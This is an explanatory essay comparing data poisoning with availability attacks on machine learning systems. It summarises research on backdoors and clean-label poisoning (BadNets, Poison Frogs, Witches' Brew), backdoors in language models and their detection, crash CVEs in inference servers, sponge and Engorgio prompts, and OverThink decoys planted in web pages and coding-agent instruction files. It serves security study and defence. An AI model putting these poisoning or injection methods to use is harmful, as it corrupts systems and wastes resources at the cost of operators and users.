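# Data poisoning and availability attacks on machine learning systems: which does more harm

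## Two kinds of attack and how to compare their harm

A machine learning system is software that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. A spam filter, for example, can learn from thousands of sorted messages which words tend to mark junk. This dependence on examples gives attackers an opening that ordinary software lacks. In data poisoning, an attacker inserts or alters training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Other attacks target the running system. They crash it, overload it until it slows down or costs too much to run, or give it inputs designed to produce wrong outputs.

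Researchers disagree about which does more harm. Poisoning has the worse reputation, partly because a corrupted model can give bad answers for a long time before anybody notices. But a system that has stopped working helps nobody, and some researchers rank that as the worst outcome. The disagreement is hard to settle because the categories overlap. Poisoning is a method of attack, and loss of service is one of the results an attacker can use it to achieve.

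### How developers train, deploy and retrain a model

*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes how models are usually developed. Developers collect and label data, set part of it aside for testing, and train the model on the rest. They then measure the model's accuracy on the test data and, if they are satisfied with the result, deploy the model on new inputs.

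Training itself is a search for numbers. A model is a function h(x; θ) that turns an input x into an output, where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. In supervised learning each training input xᵢ comes with a correct answer yᵢ. The training algorithm, as Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) explain in *SoK*, looks for the θ that makes the average error over n examples as small as possible:

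average error = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ measures how far an output lies from the correct answer. A poisoner changes some of the pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), so training produces a different θ. An attacker who sends misleading inputs to a finished model can choose only x. Developers assume that the inputs a model receives in use will resemble the ones it trained on, and Papernot and colleagues trace most attacks to an adversary who breaks that assumption, either during training or in use.

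An attacker can reach the collection stage whenever developers take data from strangers. For example, makers of malware detectors download labelled samples from outside vendors, and developers of large language models scrape text from the web.

Attackers can interfere with training when developers do not do all of it themselves. Some developers download a model that someone else has trained and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on a smaller dataset. Others pay an outside firm to train the model, and a dishonest firm can return a doctored model as long as it passes the buyer's accuracy test. In federated learning, several parties train one model together by sending parameter updates to a central server. A party can corrupt the model without any false data by sending false updates, which is called a gradient attack.

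Testing is more a chance to catch an attack than a way for one to get in. A model that errs only on a few chosen inputs will pass, but one with ruined accuracy will usually fail. Cinà and colleagues give this likely failure as the main reason researchers have seldom designed accuracy-ruining attacks for outsourced training.

Once the system is running, anyone who can use it can send it inputs. Many systems built on language models also read web pages, emails or documents as they work, and an attacker can plant instructions in that material. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Attackers can also crash the ordinary software that the model runs on, or flood it with requests, as they could with any other software.

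Many systems retrain at intervals on data from their own operation, so a message that reaches a spam filter today may become a training example next week. Anyone who can send mail to such a filter can therefore add to its training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an industrial case. Some detectors of attacks on industrial plants retrain on live sensor readings because a plant's normal signals drift over the years. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can teach the detector to accept them, so that a real attack later goes unnoticed.

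### Integrity and availability

Security specialists sort attacks by the property that the attacker wants to break. An integrity attack is deliberate interference that makes a working system give wrong outputs that serve the attacker. An availability attack is deliberate interference that keeps users from getting timely, usable service. Both definitions stay close to NIST's, and both describe an aim. Where the attacker intervenes, in training or in the running system, is a separate matter, so the two distinctions cross:

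| Point of attack | Aim: integrity | Aim: availability |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A road-sign classifier learns to read any stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed-limit sign | A spam filter learns to associate ordinary words with spam and blocks normal mail |
| Running system | A criminal alters a piece of malware until the detector passes it as harmless | Planted text on a web page makes a chatbot carry out a long task before it answers |

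The road-sign attack is a backdoor, meaning behaviour planted in training that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. To plant one, an attacker adds the sticker to a small share of the training images and changes their labels. The classifier still reads clean signs correctly. The spam-filter attack is availability poisoning, which aims to make a model useless on most inputs. Nelson and colleagues designed a version in 2008 that used spam messages containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. The altered malware is an adversarial input, and using one against a trained model is also called evasion. The chatbot example is a resource exhaustion attack, in which the input makes the model use far more time, energy or money than normal.

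*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) filled the lower right-hand cell with an attacker who floods a victim's inbox. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field's first ten years, has a similar grid with a dash in that cell. By 2025 NIST had an entry for the cell, the energy-latency attack, which is its name for resource exhaustion. The dash probably reflects what researchers had been studying, since flooding a server was not a new idea in 2017.

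The definitions of integrity and availability have also changed. In the 2010 scheme by Barreno and colleagues, which concerns filters, an attack violates integrity if it lets harmful inputs through and availability if it blocks benign ones. Suppose a company trains a customer's spam filter to block all mail from one competitor. Under the 2010 scheme, this is a targeted availability attack. Under NIST's, it is targeted poisoning, which counts as an integrity attack and changes the output for a few chosen inputs while the rest stay normal. NIST's classification is better for comparing harm because the filter still works for everyone except the competitor.

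Integrity and availability attacks are hard to separate partly because availability is a property of whole systems. Papernot and colleagues call it "ill defined for a model in isolation". In their example, an attacker shows a self-driving car's camera something that makes the car stop at once. The model's wrong output is an integrity failure, but the stopped car also blocks the motorway for everyone behind it, which is an availability failure. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) describes a similar case, in which a network relies on a model to detect intruders and the whole network may go down if an attacker can corrupt the model's judgements. Whether such attacks break integrity or availability depends on how much of the model's surroundings one counts as part of the system.

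### Where NIST puts each attack

The NIST taxonomy of March 2025, written by people from NIST, the US and UK government AI institutes, Northeastern University and Cisco, is the nearest thing to an official vocabulary. It treats predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, separately from generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. For each, it lists attacks under the property the attacker violates.

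In the predictive index, availability violations include data poisoning, model poisoning (direct tampering with a model's parameters, of which gradient attacks are one form) and energy-latency attacks. Evasion is listed under integrity, along with targeted and backdoor poisoning. Model poisoning and clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker can alter examples but not their labels, appear under both headings. The generative index lists prompt injection and the general entry "data poisoning" under both. Since June 2025, NIST's web page for the document has carried a notice of an error on the page where the index begins. The error matters little here because Vassilev and colleagues also write in the body of the text that poisoning can cause either kind of violation.

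Poisoning therefore has no single place in the scheme. It is a row of the grid and availability attacks are a column, so the two are not rival categories, and poisoning attacks that target availability belong to both.

NIST's taxonomy also leaves out some attacks that the popular contrast includes. It covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leaves attacks on the hosting platform to traditional cybersecurity. It therefore often excludes crash attacks, in which an input or request makes the software around a model stop. Crash attacks still belong in a comparison of harm because users lose access to the model whichever layer fails. Adversarial inputs belong in it too, even though NIST counts them as integrity attacks, because they are the best-known way of attacking a model after training and omitting them would leave out half of the alternatives to poisoning.

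### Two meanings of "availability attack"

Security engineers usually use "availability attack" to mean an attack that takes a service down or makes it too slow to use. In many machine learning papers, the same term means poisoning that ruins a model's accuracy, even though the server may still be running and responding within milliseconds.

The second usage has a reasonable origin. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) defines an availability violation as one that compromises normal functionality and so denies service to legitimate users. A classifier that gets most inputs wrong does deny them service. Papernot and colleagues had already extended the term to cover the quality of outputs as well as speed and access.

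Some researchers have since narrowed the term "availability attack" again, in a different way. In *Beyond Full Poisoning*, Yu and Sakuma (2025) reserve it for changes to training data that are too small to see and that lower a model's overall accuracy. They class it separately from "indiscriminate" poisoning, where the attacker may also add new examples or alter existing ones without limit, although other researchers treat indiscriminate poisoning as the standard attack on availability. The roles in their set-up are also unusual, because the "attacker" publishes images and wants to stop others from training on them, while the "victim" downloads the images and trains a model anyway. This usage is still current and appears in the title of *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* (2026).

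From here on, "availability attack" is used in the engineer's sense of an attack that causes a loss of service, whether the attacker acts during training or afterwards. "Availability poisoning" is poisoning that makes a model useless on most inputs. It counts as an availability attack only when the service becomes unusable in practice, so a fall in a benchmark score is not enough. If a photo-sorting tool drops from 95% accuracy to 65%, some people would still use it, but a medical classifier with the same drop has to be taken out of service.

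### A common measure of harm

Labels alone cannot rank attacks, so the comparison needs a sum that applies to every cell of the grid:

expected harm = P × (D × T + R)

P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, D the damage per hour while the effect lasts, T the number of hours it lasts, and R the cost of repair. The formula matches Vassilev and colleagues' definition of risk as the extent of a threat combined with the severity of the outcome. P represents the threat, and the terms in the bracket represent the severity.

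During an outage, D is the value of the service that users lose in an hour. For an integrity attack, D is the number of wrong outputs per hour multiplied by the harm each one does, which varies a good deal. Barreno and colleagues assign a separate cost to every combination of input, true label and predicted label, so a blocked job offer can count for more than an advertisement that gets through. A backdoor does no damage until somebody presents the trigger, so its D has to be an average over hours when the trigger is used and hours when it isn't. T includes the time before anyone notices the attack.

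How quickly a victim discovers poisoning can determine whether it does more harm than a crash, as these invented figures show. Suppose a crash attack on an online shop's recommendation system works half the time, costs the shop $10,000 an hour for three hours and takes $2,000 to repair. The expected harm is 0.5 × (10,000 × 3 + 2,000), or $16,000. A poisoning attack on the same system works one time in ten. When it works, it costs the shop $200 an hour by steering some customers towards worse products, and retraining costs $50,000. If the shop discovers the poisoning after 60 days, or 1,440 hours, the expected harm is 0.1 × (200 × 1,440 + 50,000), or $33,800, about twice that of the crash. If the shop discovers it after a week, the expected harm is $8,360, about half that of the crash. The expected harms are equal if discovery takes 550 hours, a little over three weeks.

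P applies to a single attempt, so the formula understates the danger from an attacker who can try a thousand times at almost no cost. The cost of an attempt also varies by attack, which affects how many attempts attackers make.

The formula captures three kinds of harm badly or not at all. The first is irreversible injury. Papernot and colleagues mention a car that misreads a traffic sign and accelerates. The effect may last two seconds, which makes T tiny, but no spending on repair can undo a pedestrian's death. The second is loss of trust. Barreno and colleagues point out that users who detect a failure may abandon the system. These users may stay away long after the operator has fixed the fault and T has ended. The third is harm to people outside the operator's control, because the formula adds up losses without regard to who bears them. The operator usually pays R, while much of D can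 fall on people who never chose the system and have no say in how fast anyone repairs it, such as a hospital's patients or the drivers stuck behind the stationary car.

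## The case that poisoned training data does more harm

Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) made the best-known claim about the severity of data poisoning, calling it the "greatest security threat in machine learning today". It gave this warning to security reviewers because the field had no standard ways of detecting poisoned data or limiting its effects, and because developers depended on unvetted public datasets. It advised reviewers to assume that an attacker had already corrupted the training data, and to ask how they would detect it.

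In the formula for expected harm, P × (D × T + R), unvetted data raises P, the chance of success, and poor detection raises T, the hours the effect lasts. Neither reason concerns how much damage poisoning does, and Marshall and colleagues gave only examples of that. An attacker might submit a legitimate antivirus program as malware so that detectors learn to block it, or break into a trusted website that publishes oil-futures prices and corrupt the models that companies train on those prices. Marshall and colleagues gave only one kind of poisoning, targeted poisoning, their top severity rating.

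### What Microsoft and government agencies advise now

By 2026 Microsoft had dropped the ranking. Its *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* mentions poisoning alongside adversarial attacks and model theft, and gives far more space to prompt injection and to AI agents that misuse their tools. Microsoft's claim that failures of trust or correctness do the most lasting damage still gives the older view some support. But attackers can also cause wrong outputs with misleading inputs, so the claim is a reason to worry about wrong outputs in general.

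The complaint that backdoors are hard to detect is also less true than it was. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes several signs of a backdoor in a language model. Such a model tends to process the trigger separately from the rest of the prompt. Its output becomes less random when the trigger appears, because the trigger forces one fixed response, and the model tends to reproduce memorised pieces of the poisoned data. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* sets out the method's limits. It needs the model's parameters, so a customer who can only send queries to somebody else's model cannot use it. It also cannot repair a backdoored model, and a model that fails the scan is usually thrown away.

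Government agencies still give both of the 2019 reasons. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the NSA, CISA and the FBI, with partner agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, call the poisoning of web-scale datasets a viable threat that does not require great sophistication. They describe filtering such data as a "best-effort endeavor" and warn that developers who build on a poisoned model may inherit its faults even if they never use poisoned data themselves. They do not call poisoning the greatest threat or compare it with attacks that stop a service.

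They advise operators to treat slow changes in a system's performance as natural drift in the data, and abrupt changes as a likely attack. That rule should catch availability poisoning, which makes accuracy collapse, but it would miss a backdoor, which leaves performance on ordinary inputs unchanged.

### What 28 organisations said they feared

Much of poisoning's reputation rests on one survey, *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020). It also came from Microsoft, and two of the people who worked on it, Andrew Marshall and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, had written the 2019 guidance with two others. The team interviewed people at 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. At each, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. They then read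 out a list of eleven attacks and asked which would affect the organisation most.

Ten respondents chose poisoning, more than chose any other attack. Six chose model stealing, four chose backdoored models, and four chose model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs private training data from a model's outputs. Three chose membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data, and two chose adversarial inputs. The published answers add up to 29, although there were only 28 organisations and each could pick only one attack.

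Later researchers overstated this result. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* that the companies were "significantly more afraid" of poisoning than of other attacks on machine learning. But about a third of the answers named poisoning, or nearly half if we include backdoors, which attackers often plant by poisoning.

The survey cannot be used to rank poisoning above an outage, because its list did not include denial of service. The nearest entry, exploiting flaws in the software that a model depends on, got no votes.

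Respondents were also naming attacks they feared, not ones they had suffered, and few of them knew the subject well. Only five of the 28 organisations claimed a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. One security analyst told the interviewers that the main threats were phishing and ordinary malware, and that attacks on models looked "futuristic". Kumar and colleagues suspected that poisoning got some of its votes because of the fame of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft suspended in 2016 after what they call a poisoning attack. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) summarises later interviews with 72 practitioners, which again found low awareness, because developers put working features ahead of security. The survey is decent evidence that companies worried about poisoning in 2020, but it does little to show that they were right to.

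### How an attacker hides a fault in a working model

Experiments make a better case than opinion does. They show that an attacker can build a fault into a model that passes its tests, and the clearest example is the backdoor. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, planted one in a network that reads handwritten digits, as follows:

1. They chose a trigger that never occurs in normal data, a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner of the image, where real digits are always dark.
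2. They copied a random share of the training images and added the bright pixel to the copies.
3. They gave each copy the label they wanted the network to produce, for example "8" on a picture of a 7.
4. They put the copies in with the untouched originals and trained the network, adjusting the training settings where necessary.

The method works because training looks for the parameters θ with the lowest average error over all the examples, including the false ones. The bright pixel appears only in the false examples, so the network can fit them without getting the honest ones wrong. The result meets two conditions at once:

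accuracy on clean test data ≥ a*

h(x; θ) = the attacker's label, whenever x contains the trigger

Here a* is the accuracy the model's buyer requires. Buyers test on clean images, so they check only the first condition.

Gu and colleagues tested all 90 ways of making a network misread one digit as another. The error rate on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained on unpoisoned data, and the trigger failed at most 0.09% of the time. The attack still worked when poisoned images made up only 10% of the training set.

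They then moved to photographs of American road signs, using a yellow square as the trigger. The poisoned network's average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained on clean data. When stop signs carried the square, it classified 90.3% of them as speed-limit signs. To test the attack outside the dataset, they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

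These attackers ran the training themselves and wrote the false labels. A clean-label attack requires less control, because the attacker alters only the images and an honest person labels them correctly. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes a targeted version, meant to make a network misclassify one particular photograph, t, without changing that photograph.

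Their method exploits the way a neural network represents images. The network turns an image x into a list of numbers, f(x), that describes its content, and the last layer sorts images by those numbers. Suppose the target t is a fish and the attacker wants the network to see a dog. The attacker starts from an ordinary dog picture, b, and looks for the image x that makes this sum as small as possible:

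‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term pulls the image towards the fish in the network's internal representation. The second keeps it looking like the original dog to a person, and β sets the balance between them. A human labeller therefore labels the image "dog". In training, the network has to shift the boundary between the classes until the image falls on the dog side, and the fish ends up there too because it lies at almost the same point in the representation.

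One such picture among 1,801 training examples was enough. Shafahi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,099 different targets and succeeded every time, while accuracy on other images fell by an average of 0.2 points from 99.5%. But the conditions strongly favoured the attack. They retrained only the last layer, which had more adjustable weights (2,048) than there were training examples, so the network could fit every example exactly. When they trained all the layers, one poisoned picture failed, because training changed the early layers so that the network grouped the picture with its own class again. They then blended a faint copy of the target into each of 50 poisoned images, and the attack succeeded about 60% of the time in a test with birds and dogs.

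Changing the answer for a single photograph does narrow harm. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks on whole groups of similar inputs. The attacker chooses a group, either by known features such as age and sex or by using a clustering program to find images that a network represents alike, and then adds wrongly labeled examples from that group to the training data. Jagielski and colleagues measure target damage, the rise in the error rate inside the group, and collateral damage, the rise everywhere else. Ordinary targeted poisoning and availability poisoning are special cases in which the group contains one input or every input, respectively.

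On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, their attack used 126 mislabelled images, about 0.5% of the 25,000 in training, to cause a 74% error rate in one group. That group was the worst hit of 100, and the ten worst lost 52 points of accuracy on average. In tests on the five worst groups, the error rate for everything else rose by little more than one point. When the attackers chose their groups with a different type of network from the victim's, target damage fell to about 16 points.

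In another experiment, the model predicted from census-style data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Poisoning cut its accuracy for Black women whose education had ended with high school from 91.4% to 76.7%. These errors affect ordinary members of the group without anyone presenting a trigger, and they would barely show up in a check of overall accuracy.

Jagielski and colleagues also proved that some learning methods have no automatic defence. Suppose the data consist of n examples from k separate groups, and the learner decides on each group from that group's examples alone. Then an attacker who adds at most n/k examples can make the learner more likely than not to produce a different model from the one it would have learned on clean data. This is roughly because once a group has as many false labels as true ones, the false ones can't be identified from the data. The theorem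 covers methods such as nearest-neighbour, and there is some evidence that neural networks behave similarly. It does not cover human checking, so a developer could still notice the attack by using a carefully labelled test set, but only if that set includes the threatened group.

### The argument and its premises

Together, these experiments and the official warnings give an argument with four premises:

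- The fault is hidden, because the model does well on ordinary tests.
- The fault lasts, because it is in the model's parameters and restarting the system does not remove it.
- Everyone who uses the model, or builds another model on it, inherits the fault.
- The attacker chooses the error, and can choose one that is useful or especially harmful.

If all four hold, the damage per hour is high because many people suffer an error the attacker chose for its effect, and the damage lasts a long time because nobody is looking for it. By contrast, operators notice a crash quickly, and it produces no false answers for anyone to act on.

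This view is still common. ExecutiveGov, an American trade outlet that covers government contracting, recently warned that poisoning is often not obvious and that its effects may appear only much later, once a military AI system is in the field. It gave this warning while advertising a conference on the subject.

The first three premises are empirical: how long a fault stays hidden, whether it survives retraining and how many systems inherit it. The answers will differ from case to case. The experiments support concealment best, but they show only that a fault can escape an accuracy test. Scanning for backdoors or checking each group separately is a harder test. Gu and colleagues found that their road-sign backdoor partly survived retraining on Swedish signs, but one such result is little evidence of how long poisoning lasts in a working service. The agencies' warning about inheritance is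 plausible, but they give no measurement to support it.

The premise that poisoning lets an attacker choose the error is partly true by definition, since a backdoor or targeted attack that does not produce the chosen error has failed. Researchers still need to measure how precisely an attacker can choose the error and how much harm that error does. The premise also distinguishes poisoning only from crashes and overload, because someone who sends an adversarial input to a clean model chooses the error too.

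The argument does not cover availability poisoning, which ruins accuracy too openly to stay hidden.

A backdoor that the attacker uses once a year can stay secret for years but does little harm in that time. More frequent use does more harm but leaves a trail of odd mistakes that somebody may trace. A high D therefore tends to mean a low T, and a high estimate for both needs a particular reason, such as the scale of the system. Microsoft points out that a one-in-a-million failure may still happen thousands of times a day in a system with users all over the world, and those failures could be too scattered for anyone to connect.

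### Do the attacks work outside the laboratory?

All four premises assume that the poison works, but in practice the attacker usually does not know how the victim will train the model. Schwarzschild and colleagues cited the survey of companies' fears and tested whether those fears were justified. They rebuilt four published attacks on image classifiers under roughly the original conditions, then changed one condition at a time and ran 100 trials of each version.

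Small changes to the experimental setup made the attacks much less successful. Feature collision, the method of Shafahi and colleagues, succeeded 92% of the time at first. Its success rate fell to 51% when the victim used a more common training algorithm and randomly flipped and cropped the training images, as is routine. It fell to 7% when the experimenters merely mirrored the target photograph. This matters for any attack on a physical object, because a camera rarely captures an object from exactly the same angle twice. Some of the supposedly clean poisoned images were also so distorted that a person would have noticed.

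The team then put six attacks through a common benchmark, with tight limits on how far the attacker could alter an image. Some tests trained a network from nothing on data that included the poison. Others retrained the last layer of an existing network of a type the attacker had not seen. On CIFAR-10 the success rates were as follows:

| Attack | Rebuilt original conditions | Benchmark, trained from nothing | Benchmark, last layer of an unseen network |
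|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 1.3% | 7.0% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 1.0% | 6.5% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 2.7% | 9.5% |
| Bullseye polytope | not tested | 2.3% | 8.5% |
| Witches' Brew | not tested | 26.0% | not tested |

The objection is about P, the chance that an attack succeeds, which can change which attack does more harm. In the invented online shop example, a crash attack had an expected harm of $16,000. A successful poisoning that the shop discovered after 60 days cost it $338,000, so poisoning is worse on average only if more than about 4.7% of attempts succeed. At the success rates in the table for the first five attacks on models trained from scratch, the crash would be worse.

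The sixth attack is the reply. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, designed it for networks that the victim trains from nothing, where older methods had mostly failed. At each step of training, the algorithm moves the parameters in the direction that most reduces the error on the current examples. This direction comes from the gradient of the error. Geiping and colleagues worked out the direction that would teach the network the wrong answer for their target. They then altered correctly labelled images until those images pushed the parameters the same way, by making this quantity as small as possible:

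1 − cos(gradient for the target with the wrong label, summed gradients of the poisoned images with their correct labels)

The cosine is 1 when the two directions coincide, and an ordinary training step on the poisoned images is then also a step towards the attacker's error. The attack compromised a standard network on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs than CIFAR-10, after changes to 0.1% of the images. No pixel value changed by more than 8 on a scale of 255.

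Witches' Brew succeeded 26% of the time, well above the shop's threshold, and Schwarzschild and colleagues accepted that some of the newer methods deserved concern. This is only a partial reply, because about three in four attempts still failed and a poisoner may have to wait for the victim's next training run to try again. The method is also less effective against many images at once. When Jagielski and colleagues used it on 30 randomly chosen images of one class, the network misclassified only 7.2% of them, although that rose to 13.4% when the 30 came from one group of similar images.

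The benchmark also doesn't cover every kind of poisoning. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested attacks on image classifiers in which the poisoned pictures were supposed to look natural and carry correct labels. They did not test the original BadNets method or subpopulation poisoning, both of which use false labels. They also warned that the share of poisoned data is a bad measure of an attacker's budget, because the same percentage had different effects in datasets of different sizes. Researchers have since backdoored language models of several sizes with a fixed 250 documents. The benchmark results apply most to an attacker who can only leave altered pictures on the web for strangers to collect, and much less to one who controls the labels or runs the training.

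## The case that stopping or slowing a system does more harm

Anyone who can send requests to a system can try to stop it, without access to its training data or waiting for the developer's next training run. The attacker can usually tell within seconds whether the attempt worked. If it did, everyone who uses the system may lose it at once, and the attack may cost the victim far more than it cost the attacker.

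In the formula for expected harm, P × (D × T + R), proponents of this view take P and D to be high and accept that T is usually short. Attackers can partly make up for the short T because the attack is easy to repeat. Suppose a poisoning attempt and a crash attempt each succeed one time in ten. The poisoner may get one attempt per training run, while the other attacker can make ten attempts in a minute. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. An attacker can also resend a successful request each time the operator restarts the system, which can extend a three-minute outage to a whole day.

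### How a request crashes a server

Operators usually run a language model inside an inference server, a program that receives requests, passes them to the model and returns the answers. Like other software, it can stop if a request contains a value the programmers did not expect and it does not handle the resulting error. Because the hardware is expensive, many people usually share one server, so one bad request can cut all of them off. A malformed model file can also stop the server, which reads sizes and memory locations from the file and may use them without checking.

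Developers disclosed and fixed flaws of both kinds in 2025. Two were in vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server. CVE-2025-48956 (official severity score 7.5 out of 10) let anyone exhaust the server's memory, without an account, by sending one web request with an extremely large header. CVE-2025-48942 (6.5) stopped the server when a user requested an answer in a particular format but described the format incorrectly. The third, CVE-2025-0312 (7.5), was in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machines, and let an attacker crash it with a doctored model file.

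These scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which gives a complete loss of availability the same weight as a complete loss of integrity. A flaw that let a stranger alter all of a server's data, but not read it or stop the server, would also score 7.5 if other conditions were equal. The standard scores therefore don't support either side of the comparison.

A crash attack depends on a particular mistake in the code, so once the developers correct it, the attack stops working on every server with the update installed. Resource exhaustion is harder to fix because it exploits something the system is meant to do.

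### Why some requests cost so much

A traditional denial-of-service attack relies on volume, such as millions of requests that fill a network connection. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, contrast this with attacks in which a single request of ordinary size causes a disproportionate amount of computation. Filters that count requests or measure their size often let such a request through. Among older attacks, the most similar is the complexity attack, in which a short input triggers a conventional program's slowest case.

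Language models are exposed to this because their work varies so much from one request to the next. They read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produce their output one token at a time. Recent models also write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the provider often hides it from the user. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the provider's cost for one request as follows:

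cost ≈ κ × (input tokens + reasoning tokens + answer tokens)

Here κ is the cost of processing one token, including hardware time and energy. The provider can measure the input before accepting it, but the other two quantities depend on how the model responds, so nobody knows them until the model finishes.

The formula is linear, but very long outputs take more computation than it predicts. To produce each new token, the model refers back to all the earlier ones, so writing n tokens takes about 1 + 2 + … + n, or n(n + 1)/2, references. That is about 500,000 for 1,000 tokens and 50 million for 10,000, so ten times the text needs about a hundred times the references. Total computation grows less steeply because these references are only part of the work.

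### Sponge examples, the first attack of this kind

In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) described what they believed was the first denial-of-service attack on the machine learning part of a system. They noticed that two inputs of equal length could take very different amounts of energy to process.

Some inputs make a model use more time or energy than others of the same length, for two reasons. First, models divide text into tokens, and more tokens take more computation. A common word may be a single token, while an unfamiliar string breaks into many. For example, the 16-letter word "Athazagoraphobia" makes four tokens, and one typing error raises that to seven. Second, some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, and an input that produces few zeros inside the network reduces that saving.

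The team used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on breeding, to find inputs that take a lot of energy or time to process. They began with a pool of random sentences and measured how much energy or time the model used on each. They kept the 10% that used the most as parents, joined the beginning of one parent to the end of another, changed some words at random and measured again. An attacker who can only time the responses can use this method, because it requires no knowledge of the model's parameters.

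The results varied widely by task. On one English-to-German translation model, the graphics processor's energy use rose 31-fold and the time 26-fold. On an English-to-French model, both rose only about fourfold. When a model judged whether sentences were grammatical, energy use at most doubled and time rose by at most 27%. The translation models were affected most because a strange input could make them produce a very long output, whereas a yes-or-no judgement has a fixed length. Image models were also less affected.

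Even random strings of characters, chosen without any search, increased energy use more than 13-fold in one reading test. The attack also overheated some processors, which then slowed down, and occasionally crashed the software that controlled them. Researchers have since extended the idea to training, beginning with *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022).

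Sponge examples worked poorly on the chatbots that came later, which divide text differently and have a different internal structure. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on*, therefore aimed at the moment when a model stops writing. A language model ends its answer by producing a special end token, or the server cuts it off at a maximum length. The attackers used the model's own parameters to look for a prompt that made this quantity as small as possible:

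sum over all positions of P(end token) + λ × prediction error

The first term makes the model unlikely to stop at any point. The second favours text that the model is likely to continue, so that it does not drift away from the long output. λ sets the balance between the two terms. On 13 open models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, the outputs were roughly 2 to 13 times longer than normal. On the six models not further trained as assistants, the text typically reached at least 90% of the maximum length, compared with 40% or less for normal prompts.

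Engorgio prompts work poorly on newer models. When Liu and colleagues sent them to ten such models, the average output was between 282 and 731 tokens, depending on the length of the prompt, while responses to simple factual questions averaged 1,158. The comparison is a little unfair to Engorgio, which works best when the attacker has the target's parameters, because Liu and colleagues didn't use them. But an outsider attacking a commercial service can't use them either.

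### Attacks on reasoning models and agents

Models that reason at length gave attackers a new way to run up costs. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) hid a decoy problem in material, such as a web page, that a model would read while answering a user's question. The model worked through the decoy in its hidden reasoning and then answered the user as usual. This is a form of indirect prompt injection, but the planted text is a harmless puzzle, and the attacker wants the answer to stay correct so that nobody investigates.

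Three reasoning models used an average of 21,080 tokens on a Sudoku but only 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, so the hardest problems weren't the best decoys. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a puzzle with many small, checkable steps keeps the model going back and trying again.

They tested nine models with a decoy that did not depend on the user's question. The table gives results for SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, and for a set of murder mysteries that take several steps of inference to solve.

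| Model | SQuAD: reasoning tokens | SQuAD: accuracy | Mysteries: reasoning tokens | Mysteries: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 46× | 100% → 100% | 6× | 74% → 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 39× | 97% → 97% | 5× | 58% → 66% |
| o4-mini | 36× | 100% → 100% | 10× | 64% → 58% |
| o3-mini | 35× | 100% → 100% | 8× | 60% → 50% |
| Grok | 27× | 100% → 90% | 11× | 78% → 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20× | 100% → 100% | 2× | 58% → 52% |
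| GPT-5 | 20× | 100% → 99% | 6× | 80% → 74% |
| Claude 3.7 | 20× | 97% → 98% | 3× | 80% → 66% |
| Mistral | 13× | 99% → 98% | 5× | 68% → 60% |

The large multiples for SQuAD partly reflect how little reasoning its questions normally need. The o1 model's token use rose from about 160 to 7,440 on SQuAD and from 1,300 to 7,710 on the mysteries, so the decoy added roughly the same amount of work each time. On SQuAD the answers nearly always stayed correct. On the mysteries, accuracy fell by 2 to 14 points for eight of the nine models. The samples were small, but the drops suggest that an attack meant only to waste time can also make answers to harder questions worse.

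Coding agents, which write and run programs on a user's behalf, read much material written by strangers. Kumar and colleagues put decoys in the code, documentation and instruction files that these agents use. Decoys in the instruction files worked best. Reasoning tokens rose 2.8-fold in Anthropic's Claude Code, 4.3-fold in OpenAI's Codex and 12.7-fold in OpenCode, an open-source agent running the model Kimi K2.6. All three still produced programs that passed every test, so a user who checked only the result would have seen nothing wrong.

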